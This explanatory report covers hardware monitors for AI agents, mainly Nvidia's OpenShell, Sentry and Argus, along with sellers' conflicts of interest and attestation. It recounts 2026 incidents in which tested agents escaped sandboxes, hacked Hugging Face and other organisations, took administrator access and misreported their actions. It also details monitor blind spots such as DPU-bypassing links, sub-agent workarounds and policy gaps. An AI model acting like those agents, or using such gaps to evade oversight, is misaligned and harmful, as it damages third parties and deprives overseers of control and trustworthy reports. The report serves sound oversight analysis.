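# Hardware monitoring of AI agents as a commercial product, and the seller's conflict of interest

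## AI agents, their monitors and three kinds of independence

Hardware monitoring of AI agents uses a computer's own processors and network equipment to watch what AI software does on that computer and, in some products, to cut the software off. Chip makers began to offer such systems in 2026. The most prominent is the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia announced on 28 September 2026. The companies that supply these monitors also earn money from the machines that agents run on, so they have a stake in what the monitors find.

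An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code and calling other services. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, sometimes for hours. A workload consists of the agent, every program it starts and the data they use. A monitor is a system that observes a workload and may also block or stop it. The operator is the organisation that runs the agents and uses the monitor. The seller is the company that supplies the monitor, even if it charges nothing for the software.

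### One task, five layers

Suppose an online shop adds sales tax twice, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the bug, run the tests and send the corrected code to the company's shared code repository.

The request goes first to an application, the program that passes text between the model and its tools. The application sends it to the model, which runs on AI chips, often in another company's data centre. The model writes some reasoning and a command to open the file that calculates prices. The application carries out the command inside a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses a workload can reach. The operating system, which manages the machine's files, memory and processors, opens the file. The application returns the file's contents to the model, then saves the corrected line that the model writes.

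Next, the operating system starts the test program, which may start a dozen others and download a missing software package. When the tests pass, the model outputs a request to send the change, and the application sends it through the server's network connection. On many servers, that connection runs through a data processing unit (DPU), a processor that handles traffic and security separately from the main processor.

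| Layer | What a monitor can record there | What stays hidden there |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text | The request, the written reasoning, the commands the model asks for | Whether the commands ran, and what they did |
| Application | Each use of a tool, with its inputs and its result | What a program does once it has started |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made, changes in access rights | The purpose of any of it |
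| Network processor | Destination, timing and volume of traffic; the contents only if it can decrypt them | Work that never leaves the machine, unless the processor can also read main memory |
| Chip | Load, memory use, power draw, faults | Which task the calculations serve |

The upper layers carry more meaning, but the lower ones are harder for an agent to tamper with. If the model writes that the tests keep failing and that it will delete them, anyone reading the text can spot the problem, whereas on the chip the same sentence is only arithmetic. But the text is the agent's own account, and *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (Bomey, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Nvidia noted that some misbehaving agents had misreported what they did. An agent that gains administrator rights on the main processor may also be able to edit the operating system's logs.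 A monitor on a DPU can run out-of-band, meaning on a separate processor that the monitored workload does not control, so it would keep recording after such a takeover. At that level, however, an encrypted connection to the code store looks much the same whether it carries a bug fix or a customer list. Nvidia counts fewer layers, and *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that its platform enforces rules on the agents, the compute and the hardware. The trade-off is the same however the layers are divided.

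Judging each step alone can also mislead a monitor. A test program may legitimately read a stored password, and a package download may legitimately contact a new address, but a password read followed directly by contact with a new address is worth checking. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded from a real break-in that a monitor has to judge the whole chain of an agent's tool calls, because the breach existed only in the sequence. That is difficult when the layers belong to different companies. The shop's server holds the files and the network traffic, while the model's developer may hold the model's reasoning.

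### Observing, verifying and enforcing

A monitor that observes the bug fix records, for example, that a program opened a particular file and contacted a particular address at 10.42. The record doesn't stop anything by itself, and someone or something has to read it.

Verifying means establishing which software the machine runs. The usual tool is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. The shop could use attestation to confirm that its sandbox is the approved version, but not to find out what the agent then did inside it.

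Enforcement requires a policy (written rules on which actions an agent may take) and a point in the machine that can block an action. If the policy allows traffic only to the code store and one package site, the DPU can drop all other traffic. The DPU can also help quarantine the agent, which means cutting it off from networks, files or models while the rest of the machine keeps running.

A system can do one of these jobs well and still fail at the next. An approved sandbox passes verification even if it has an undiscovered flaw. A complete record helps little if the people who read it do not tell the people who can intervene. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had both problems in the summer of 2026.

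### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. No person directed the attack. The agents were looking for the test's answers, but the attack did not improve their scores. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* described the episode as the pursuit of a set objective well beyond anything the researchers had in mind.

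The fullest chronology is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, closed the routes they knew of and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again. They first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and spread through several of its clusters (groups of linked servers) the next day. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own networks and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert fired on 19 July, and a day later staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. Wheatley dates the break-in to May and June, but OpenAI's chronology places only the earlier escapes to the internet in those months.

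Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion first, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. It reported that an autonomous agent system had got into a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it did not yet know whose agents they were. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it informed law enforcement. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. In a later update to that notice, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read. In August, OpenAI wrote that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, and it reported no effect on its own customer data or products. The known harm was therefore modest for an intrusion in which agents gained administrator-level control of several Hugging Face clusters.

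OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. When it later tried its current version on the records, it concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and at least a week before the actual alert. That result may overstate how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since used its investigation to improve detection of this kind of behaviour. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. An attestation that the approved software was in place would have been accurate but would not have prevented the escape. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, later said that its own platform could have stopped the break-in, as reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to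 stop AI agents going rogue* (2026).

### Why demand for monitors rose in 2026

Laboratories might have treated the Hugging Face case as a testing accident if others had not quickly followed. About a week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Two of the three had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In early August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

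The largest figure comes from *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios in which Mills (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents where models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The sources were unnamed, and the count is loose because it mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and real use with tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the laboratories. The number is high partly because developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, all of them built so that the task had no other solution. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts. The figure is therefore a better indication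 of how much material someone has to review than of how much damage agents have done.

Counts of affected organisations are smaller and more certain. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that the company was still working through roughly 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), and that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. In October, OpenAI disclosed four further incidents. It rated two of them critical, and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) noted that months had passed before the company found or disclosed them.

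Monitors are meant to meet two needs shown by this record. The first is detection, since many operators and victims did not notice the incidents. The second is speed. Hugging Face's investigators used AI models to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it wants eventually to automate the shutdown. Software can do a lot in 30 minutes, which creates an opening for vendors who promise products that act in milliseconds.

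### Technical, financial and reporting independence

Whether anyone should rely on such a product depends partly on how independent it is, and the word covers at least three different properties.

Technical independence means that the monitored agent cannot alter or switch off the monitor. The July incident shows why buyers want this. Agents with administrator access to a cluster could have reached any monitor that ran there as ordinary software. According to TechSpot, the processor designer Arm argues that controls on a separate processor stay independent of the system that runs the agent. Separation helps, but somebody still has to send the monitor its policy and updates, and an agent that steals that person's credentials may be able to do the same.

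Financial independence means that the income of whoever runs or supplies the monitor does not depend on what it finds. Laboratories that monitor their own agents lack it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it said brought significant cost and delays to its research. It still published the findings, so a financial stake does not prove that anyone has hidden a result, but it does give outsiders a reason to want a second opinion. A seller's stake is less direct and could favor either alarming or reassuring findings. Alarming findings may slow purchases of AI machines, but more monitoring, as Bomey pointed out, takes more chips.

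Reporting independence means that findings reach someone who can act on them without the seller's or operator's permission. Hugging Face had its own logs and staff, and it went public five days before OpenAI did. The two organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models depended on Anthropic to tell them. Findings can also stall inside a company. What the OpenAI team saw in late May was not apparent to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. Outside review is a partial remedy. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But they worked with OpenAI's agreement and began after the harm was done.

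Suppose the online shop's agent runs on a server with a watchdog that has its own processor. The company that sold the server also built the watchdog, which reports only to the server's owner. The agent fails to make the tests pass, takes over the main processor and starts probing another firm's machines for a solution. The watchdog keeps running, records the unusual traffic and sends an alert. It has technical independence, at least as long as the agent cannot access the owner's credentials.

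The watchdog may have no financial independence. The seller decides which events count as alarms, and it hopes to sell the shop another server next year. A fixed fee for the watchdog would make the seller's income depend less on any one finding, but the seller would still want to keep the customer.

Reporting independence depends on who owns the server. If the shop operating the agent owns it, the alert goes only to the shop, and the firm under attack learns of it only if the shop chooses to disclose it or a law or contract requires it to. If the shop rents the server from a cloud company, the alert reaches that company, which can cut the agent off without asking the shop, although the shop is its paying customer.

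## How Nvidia's platform watches and stops an agent

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has brought to market a close counterpart to the watchdog in the shop's server. Its Open Agent Safety Platform is a reference design, a blueprint from which server makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories can build their own systems. The platform combines OpenShell, software that runs agents in sandboxes on the server's main processor, with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on the BlueField-4, Nvidia's current DPU. In October Nvidia began presenting much the same combination under the name OpenShell Reference Architecture.

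In its launch-day post, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, Nvidia (2026) blamed the summer's breakouts on a mixture of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than any single new ability. It modelled its remedy on the web browser, which the company says became safe when it started treating the code in web pages as untrusted and isolating each page in a sandbox. The comparison is fair up to a point, but browser makers still patch flaws that let pages out of their sandboxes, and an agent may spend hours looking for such flaws, which few web pages do.

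A buyer can use OpenShell without Sentry, since OpenShell is open-source and runs on local machines as well as in data centres. Sentry is optional because it needs the DPU.

### One request through OpenShell

In a variation on the online shop example, the agent may read the code repository and suggest a fix, but a programmer will submit the change. The policy therefore has to allow reading from the repository and block writing to it.

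The agent starts inside its sandbox, where the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits on files and networks. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell* product page, those limits still hold when the agent runs code it has just written or starts further programs, as the shop's tests do. OpenShell refuses access by default, so the agent can do only what the policy grants.

When the agent asks for the latest code, its request goes to the supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that checks every outbound request against the policy. The sandbox gives the agent no direct route to the network. In an undated post introducing OpenShell, Nvidia lists four details that the policy can refer to: the program making the request, the destination, the method and the path. The method is the type of web request, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. The path is the part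 of the web address after the site's name.

The shop needs all four. Git, the program that most developers use to manage code, sends a POST both when it fetches code and when it uploads code, so a "read only" rule that allows GET and blocks POST would block the fetching that the job needs. The two requests differ only in the path, which ends in "git-upload-pack" for fetching and "git-receive-pack" for uploading (the names describe the server's side of the exchange). The policy therefore has to allow the fetching path and leave out the uploading path.

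Many code stores also accept requests in GraphQL, a query language in which reads and writes usually use the same path and method, so the supervisor has to read the body of the request to tell them apart. Nvidia lists ordinary web traffic, GraphQL and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools) as traffic where the supervisor can allow reads and block writes through the same interface, once the operator has configured it. Git can also run over SSH, an encrypted protocol that is not on that list, and the shop would do best to block SSH altogether.

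With such a policy in place, the agent's requests would fare like this:

| Request | Detail that decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Git fetches the code | Approved program, destination, method and path | Allowed |
| Git uploads a corrected file | Path for uploading | Blocked |
| A script that the agent wrote fetches the code | Program not on the list | Blocked |
| Git contacts an unfamiliar server | Destination not on the list | Blocked |
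| An approved tool asks for the list of open bugs | GraphQL body contains a query | Allowed |
| The same tool marks a bug as closed | GraphQL body contains a change | Blocked |

The supervisor also controls the credential that the code store requires. OpenShell keeps the real credential outside the workload, and the supervisor inserts it only after the request passes the network check and a further check that this workload may use it. An agent that searches its own sandbox for secrets, or pastes everything it finds into a public file, therefore has no real credential to expose. Credentials are worth protecting, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained several.

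The agent can still use the credential through any request that the policy allows. If the shop gives the supervisor a credential that can write to the repository, only one rule about paths prevents an upload. A read-only credential would add a second barrier with almost no effort.

Nvidia's *What is the best way to test sandbox policies in audit mode* (2026) describes the log entry for a blocked upload, which gives the destination, the port (the numbered channel on the receiving machine), the program and the reason for refusal. A developer can watch refusals as they happen and correct the policy without restarting the sandbox. According to Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, the operator can edit some policy fields while the sandbox runs, but others lock when it starts.

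Live editing is practical because a first policy will usually block something the job needs, but it can also let an agent's permissions expand over time. An agent that is repeatedly refused will keep giving reasons to loosen the rule, and a busy developer may agree. OpenShell records each decision to allow or deny in an audit trail, which would help an investigator afterwards but would not make the developer more careful.

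A shop with one agent could manage all this by hand, but a large operator could not. CoreWeave, a cloud company, found that a single rack of servers with Vera, Nvidia's own CPU, could hold more than 11,000 agent environments at once, according to the AI-generated summary of a post by Nvidia (2026) on the reference architecture. For operators of this size, OpenShell's gateway creates and closes sandboxes, distributes policies, and gives different teams separate workspaces and permissions. Anyone who took over the gateway could presumably loosen the rules for thousands of agents at once, so it needs better protection than any single sandbox.

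### What the policy prover proves

With so many policies, some will permit more than their authors meant. The policy prover looks for these mistakes before an agent can find them. The operator first sets a ceiling that no policy may exceed, such as "no agent may write to a repository". The prover then uses formal logic to compare a policy with the ceiling.

In logical terms, let *P(a)* mean that the policy permits action *a*, and let *C(a)* mean that the ceiling permits it. The question is whether any action exists for which

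*P(a)* is true and *C(a)* is false.

If the policy allows an action that exceeds the ceiling, the prover can produce an example. If the prover rules out any such action, the policy stays under the ceiling for every action that the prover's model can describe. Testing cannot give that assurance, because a tester tries a few hundred requests and the number of possible paths has no practical limit.

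Suppose a developer at the shop writes a rule that lets Git send POST requests to any path under the shop's repositories. The rule looks harmless and passes a quick test in which the agent fetches code. The prover would return a counterexample, a POST request from Git to a path ending in "git-receive-pack", and the developer could then narrow the rule. Nvidia adds that the check includes access contributed by outside service providers. If the shop connects a project-management service that brings its own permission to edit code, a reviewer who reads only the shop's own rules could easily miss that permission.

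The proof covers only the written rules. It assumes that the supervisor applies the policy correctly, that the kernel has no vulnerabilities, and that the outside service behaves as modeled. For example, some badly designed web services change data in response to a GET request, and a prover that treats every GET as a read would approve the change. A prover would have caught the unknown flaws in OpenAI's sandbox only if they were in the written rules.

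Groups of agents make the problem harder. Ali Golshan, Nvidia's senior director of AI software, told reporters that the tools use mathematical formulas to detect workarounds, such as an agent starting several sub-agents to get past a block on itself, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face hack* (Nellis, 2026). Suppose one of the shop's sub-agents can read the customer list but has no network access, while another can post to the web but cannot read the list. Each policy is safe alone, but if both sub-agents can use the same folder, together they can leak the list. To catch this, a prover would have to treat the folder as a channel and check the combined permissions. It is unclear from Golshan's remark whether Nvidia's does.

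### Sentry and the path to the model

OpenShell runs on the same machine as the agent it contains, so an agent that compromises the kernel may also reach the supervisor. An agent that is allowed to send requests to a website can also put private data in them. Nvidia's introductory post therefore goes too far when it claims that even an agent compromised by an attacker cannot override the policies or leak private data. Nvidia itself argues for Sentry on the grounds that software on the main processor could fail.

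Sentry's main advantage is its position between the agent and its model. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a layout in which agents run on Vera processors and the BlueField-4 DPU sits on the server's only path to the model. An agent needs a new reply from its model before it can choose each step, and every exchange crosses the DPU. Sentry can therefore examine what the agent sends and receives without relying on the agent's own reports.

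A component called DOCA Tower does this. DOCA is Nvidia's software kit for its DPUs. Tower is a proxy, a relay that receives traffic, inspects it and passes it on, and Nvidia built it on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. The post opens with a summary that Nvidia labels as AI-generated and possibly incomplete. According to that summary, Tower ends the encrypted connection at the DPU, which lets it read the contents, and checks each request against rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that returns a decision when given a request and a set of rules.

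Written rules can't cover everything, so specialised AI models also classify the agent's messages and look for drift in its behaviour. A classifier in the path of the traffic holds each message until it has classified it, so it can block the first bad message but delays all the good ones. A classifier that works on a copy of the traffic causes no delay, but it can flag a bad message only after the message has gone through.

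According to the summary, Sentry can also apply policies based on what is running on the server, using container hashes, the integrity of running programs and approved lists of software components. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and its hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. The shop could allow only the approved container to reach the model, so an agent that had rewritten its own software would get no more replies.

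The DPU can quarantine an agent from the same position. If it blocks the path to the model, the agent cannot choose its next step, and Sentry need not first find and stop each of the agent's programs. But a script that the agent has already started does not need the model, and will keep scanning addresses or deleting files. The DPU can also drop the script's network traffic if it passes through the DPU, but deletions on the server's own disk will continue until someone stops the script on the main processor.

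Sentry keeps its records on the DPU, away from an agent that has taken over the server. The records link the agent's messages to the policy decisions and the tools it used, so an investigator can follow the sequence of events instead of seeing only a list of addresses. Nvidia describes the records as tamper-evident. Systems commonly achieve this by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a reader can detect later changes. This doesn't show that the records are complete, which depends on what Sentry was able to observe.

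### How Argus reads the server's memory

Network traffic does not always show which program sent it. A connection to an unfamiliar address could come from the agent, a routine software update or an outside intruder. To tell them apart, the DPU has to look inside the server, which it does using DOCA Argus.

Nvidia introduced Argus before Sentry, as a general security tool for data centres. Nvidia grouped it with the BlueField processors in a wider range of cybersecurity products, and TechRadar reported that it uses memory forensics, which reconstructs a computer's activity from the contents of its memory. The October post on Sentry lists memory inspection among Sentry's functions, and the AI-generated summary names Argus as the part that performs it. Sentry is most likely the complete watchdog, with Tower inspecting the traffic and Argus inspecting the memory. Argus also exists without Sentry,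 so a customer who has Argus may not have Sentry's control over the path to the model.

The general method of memory forensics is well established. A device on a server's internal connections can copy parts of main memory directly, without help from any program on the main processor. The copy is raw bytes, so the forensic software needs a map for the exact version of the operating system, which shows where the kernel's main tables are and how the records in them are laid out.

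On Linux, the kernel keeps a record for every running process, and each record contains the memory address of the next. The software starts at a known record and follows the chain, reading each process's number, name, access rights and the process that started it. Each record also leads to a table of open files, which includes network connections. From this table, the software finds the network addresses and ports at both ends of each connection. It has to translate nearly every memory address it follows, because programs and the kernel use virtual addresses that differ from the physical locations in the memory chips.

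In the shop's case, Tower might detect a connection to a server that no one has approved. The memory reader finds the same connection in the table of process 4312. The agent started the test program, which started process 4312, so the DPU can attribute the connection to the agent's job. The operator can then quarantine that agent without disturbing the others on the machine.

The method has known weak points. Memory changes while the device is copying it, and a program that runs for a few thousandths of a second may start and finish between two readings. An intruder who controls the kernel can remove a process from the chain without stopping it, so good forensic software also searches the rest of memory for stray records. If the server lets its main processor decide which memory a device may read, the intruder might block the DPU's access, although a sudden loss of access would be suspicious.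 Some processors encrypt a workload's memory, which a DPU could not read without the key.

Argus also does not block anything by itself, at least according to Lockwood, who reviewed the storage version of the BlueField-4 and had helped the storage company VAST design its use of the product. In Lockwood's account, Argus inspects memory and reports to an outside security platform, while another component, DOCA Flow, inspects or blocks network traffic. Something has to connect Argus's report to Flow's block, and if that connection runs through a security platform elsewhere in the company, or through a person, quarantine will take longer.

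### What the DPU cannot see

A lot of data moves inside an AI data centre without crossing a DPU. WWT, a technology reseller, cites traffic on NVLink, which joins Nvidia's AI chips to each other, and on InfiniBand, a fast network between servers. Argus can gather some information about InfiniBand traffic, such as which machines are communicating with each other, but the contents don't pass through the DPU. Nvidia describes a system called BlueField Astra that extends the DPU's control to some of this traffic. The DPU sets the network rules for traffic between AI processors, while the data itself travels through separate network cards, so the DPU can restrict which machines exchange data without reading what they exchange.

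This gap is minor for the shop's agent, because its commands, downloads and uploads go through the ordinary network connection. It would matter more in a laboratory. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, move between AI chips on these links, so an agent could copy a model onto neighbouring chips without sending the weights through the DPU.

The monitoring also covers only machines with the required hardware. Nvidia builds a BlueField-4 into every computing and storage system of Vera Rubin, its current generation of data-centre equipment. An operator with older servers, or with another maker's network processors, does not get Sentry by installing OpenShell. OpenShell's own use of hardware features began with Nvidia's processor, and in September the company was still working with Arm and Intel to support theirs. An agent that breaks into another organisation's servers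 can also run code there. A watchdog on the agent's original server would detect the instructions going out and the results coming back, but not the code running on the other servers.

Harmful acts that look like permitted ones are the hardest to deal with, because more hardware doesn't help. The shop's agent is allowed to edit the file that calculates prices, since that is its job. It could fix the tax bug and also introduce a flaw that exposes customers' addresses, while every file it opens and connection it makes complies with the policy. Sentry's classifiers might flag something odd in the exchange with the model. Otherwise, the shop depends on the programmer who reviews the change.

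### How much "milliseconds" promises

Nvidia advertises that Sentry contains threats in milliseconds. According to the summary of its reference architecture post, the system can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when it detects a policy violation. As worded, this figure is measured from detection, so it covers the time to cut the agent off and perhaps the time to decide on a response. The total delay also includes the time to notice the problem.

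Data could leak even during the last step. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* reported that the storage version of the BlueField-4 can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits a second. That figure doesn't measure how quickly the DPU reacts, but it does give an upper limit on how much data could pass through before it reacts. At 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, 1 gigabyte can pass in 10 milliseconds. Few agents would have the whole connection to themselves, so the table also includes a more ordinary speed of 1 gigabit a second.

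| Time until the agent is cut off | Data sent at 800 gigabits a second | Data sent at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1 gigabyte | 1.25 megabytes |
| 1 second | 100 gigabytes | 125 megabytes |
| 30 minutes | 180 terabytes | 225 gigabytes |

The bottom row shows OpenAI's half-hour limit for checking a severe alert. A 10-millisecond cut-off is much better protection against the theft of large files, but it does far less to protect small secrets. A 1,000-byte credential takes 8 microseconds to send on the slower connection, so more than a thousand of them could be sent before the cut-off.

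The only reliable protection for something that small is to refuse the request before it leaves. OpenShell's supervisor and Sentry's proxy can both do this when a written rule covers the case, so the speed of quarantine hardly matters there. Fast quarantine is most useful for behaviour that no single rule forbids, which the system can detect only after watching several steps. Detection is also likely to take longest in those cases. In July, eight days passed between the agents' first code on Hugging Face's servers and the alert at OpenAI, and faster quarantine would have saved almost none of that time.

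TechRadar and GamesBeat both repeat Nvidia's claim that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing "agentless" products, which are security tools that install no program on the machine they monitor. (The term is unrelated to AI agents.) The claim is hard to interpret without knowing how fast those products are. If the older product scans a machine once an hour, a thousandth of that interval is 3.6 seconds; if it scans once a day, the result is nearly a minute and a half. The figure also doesn't measure how many threats Argus misses.

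### Tests, release and price

The measurements Nvidia has publicised also concern speed. CoreWeave found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading competitor's processor, and that agents completed their cycle of work 1.8 times as fast. On 1 December Nvidia announced that security companies including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had run their agent-safety models up to 20 times faster on another of its products, the Groq 3 LPX. Faster models could make it practical to hold each message until it has been checked, but the checks will not necessarily be more accurate.

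As of early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor anyone else appeared to have published a test of Sentry's detection. Buyers can assess Sentry's design, but to judge its performance they would need to know how many staged escapes it caught, how long it took to cut an agent off after the first forbidden act, and how often it interrupted agents that were behaving properly.

OpenShell is easier to assess because anyone can download and examine its code. It was in early preview when Nvidia first described it. Nvidia now documents version 0.1.x and describes its release schedule as stable. Nellis reported that Nvidia made its safety tools available on 28 September. No separate release date or list price for Sentry had appeared by early December, and its cost will depend on whether the customer already owns servers with a BlueField-4.

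Nvidia launched the platform with dozens of partners, including Anthropic, and its December announcement names IBM, Palantir, Databricks and others as adopters of OpenShell. This is decent evidence that companies want the software, but weak evidence that it works. Lockwood found problems with some partners' announcements about the storage version of the BlueField-4. One storage company, MinIO, promised to enforce security through an Nvidia component that does not support the type of storage MinIO provides. Lockwood worked on VAST's design and so is not neutral, but readers can check this technical objection.

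### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

Nvidia's boldest claim is that its platform "could have stopped the breach" in July if leading AI laboratories had adopted it early enough for their model tests. Justin Boitano, who runs Nvidia's enterprise computing business, made the claim to reporters and limited it to what Nvidia knew of the case. Nellis's report opens with the stronger "would have stopped", but Boitano's quoted word is "could". Nvidia also had an interest in the subject because it was the buyer of Hugging Face, for $13 billion, according to Nellis.

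There is a good argument in Boitano's favour. A test of hacking skill such as ExploitGym can be set up to need only the model, the target software and perhaps a few packages from outside. An operator could set the DPU to allow only the traffic needed for those. An agent that escaped its sandbox and took over the main processor would still have to send its traffic through the DPU, which would drop anything addressed to Hugging Face. This would work without a classifier recognising an attack or anyone at OpenAI keeping watch.

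But this assumes the policy has no usable gap. OpenAI did not intend to give its agents unrestricted internet access, yet they were back online within days of its first attempt to block them. If the policy let even one machine in the test network contact outside sites for a legitimate purpose, an agent that took over that machine could try to get out by the same route. The policy prover would help only if someone had described that route to it.

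The argument also assumes that the DPUs were placed so that Sentry covered every machine from which the agents could reach the internet, not only the servers on which they started. That would have meant covering many machines, because the agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The argument further assumes that the agents could not have obtained the credentials for managing the DPUs. No laboratory could have bought the complete platform in July. Nvidia had instructions for OpenShell online by March, but it did not announce the platform with Sentry until late September.

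The most doubtful assumption is that OpenAI would have switched on Nvidia's monitoring. OpenAI had left its own monitor off for these tests, deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and let testing resume after the first incident. It might likewise have exempted the tests from Nvidia's monitoring, or lifted a quarantine that seemed to interfere with them.

Boitano's claim is therefore plausible if a strict policy had been in force on every relevant machine and staff had not overridden it. But under those conditions an ordinary firewall on separate network equipment might have stopped the agents too. Sentry could also have traced the traffic to a particular agent, read its exchanges with the model and cut it off from the model, all of which would have shortened the investigation. Nvidia and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by running the same models through ExploitGym again, inside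 the platform and with no real targets within reach. No report of such a test had appeared by early December.

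## How chip makers propose to verify what software runs

Nvidia's claim about the July breach assumes a strict policy on every relevant machine. A company that owns its servers can check them for this policy, but one that rents them has only the cloud company's word, and a regulator usually has even less evidence. Attestation lets renters and regulators check which software a machine has loaded without trusting its operator, although they have to trust the chip maker instead.

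Chip makers developed these systems mainly for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the cloud company that processes it. Before sending any data, the customer wants proof that the protection is working.

### How a chip records its software

Suppose the online shop rents a server and wants to know that it runs the approved sandbox. Three programs start in turn: the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), the operating system and the sandbox. Before each program starts, a component that is already running computes the program's hash. This hash is the program's measurement, and the chip joins it to a running record:

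*new record = H(old record ‖ measurement)*

Here *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means placing two values end to end.

Real hashes are long (AMD's have 96 hexadecimal digits), so this example uses a simplified version. Each measurement is a three-digit number, and the new record is the last three digits of (7 × old record) + measurement. The record starts at 0. In the right-hand column, someone has altered the operating system, which changes its measurement from 583 to 129.

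| Program | Record with approved software | Record with altered operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (214) | 214 | 214 |
| Operating system (583 or 129) | 081 | 627 |
| Sandbox (376) | 943 | 765 |

The sandbox is the same in both columns, but the final records differ because each record depends on everything before it. The final record also depends on the order, so it would have been 701 if the approved sandbox had started before the approved operating system.

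The toy rule is easy to cheat. After altering the operating system, an attacker could make harmless changes to the sandbox until its measurement came to 554, which would bring the final record back to 943. That would take about a thousand attempts, but with a hash as long as AMD's, the expected number has 116 digits.

Each program must be measured before it starts. The altered operating system could lie about the sandbox, but its own measurement would already be in the record, which software can add to but cannot reset without a restart. Something also has to measure the firmware, so the chain has to begin with code and a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Every later check relies on this code and key, called the root of trust, which no earlier component checks.

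AMD's system applies the same principle to pages of memory rather than whole programs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, describes a small processor inside the chip that starts before the main cores and measures the initial memory of a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others). For each page, the processor hashes the previous record together with the page's contents, address, type and access permissions, so loading the same code at a different address also changes the result.

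### From a record to a verdict

The chip signs the record with a key that no other component can read, so the cloud company cannot fake the number 943 by typing it into a message. The shop first sends a random number, which the chip includes in the signed report, so the cloud company cannot reuse an old one. The report can also contain a fingerprint of the key that secures the connection to the shop. Without that fingerprint, the cloud company could run altered software on one server and pass along a genuine report from another.

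The verifier, the software that examines the report for the shop, then checks a chain of certificates. The chip maker's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key in this chip. The verifier also checks that the maker has not revoked any of them. It compares the record with the expected value only after these checks pass.

The shop could calculate the expected value itself by building the three programs from source code, but its copies would have to match the originals byte for byte, and a timestamp inside one file is enough to prevent a match. OpenShell's code is public, so an outsider could at least attempt this. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce such software, notes that not every user has to repeat the work, since people can rely on values that a wider community has checked. If nobody outside can reproduce the software,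 the expected value comes from its supplier, and the shop learns only that the server runs what the supplier shipped.

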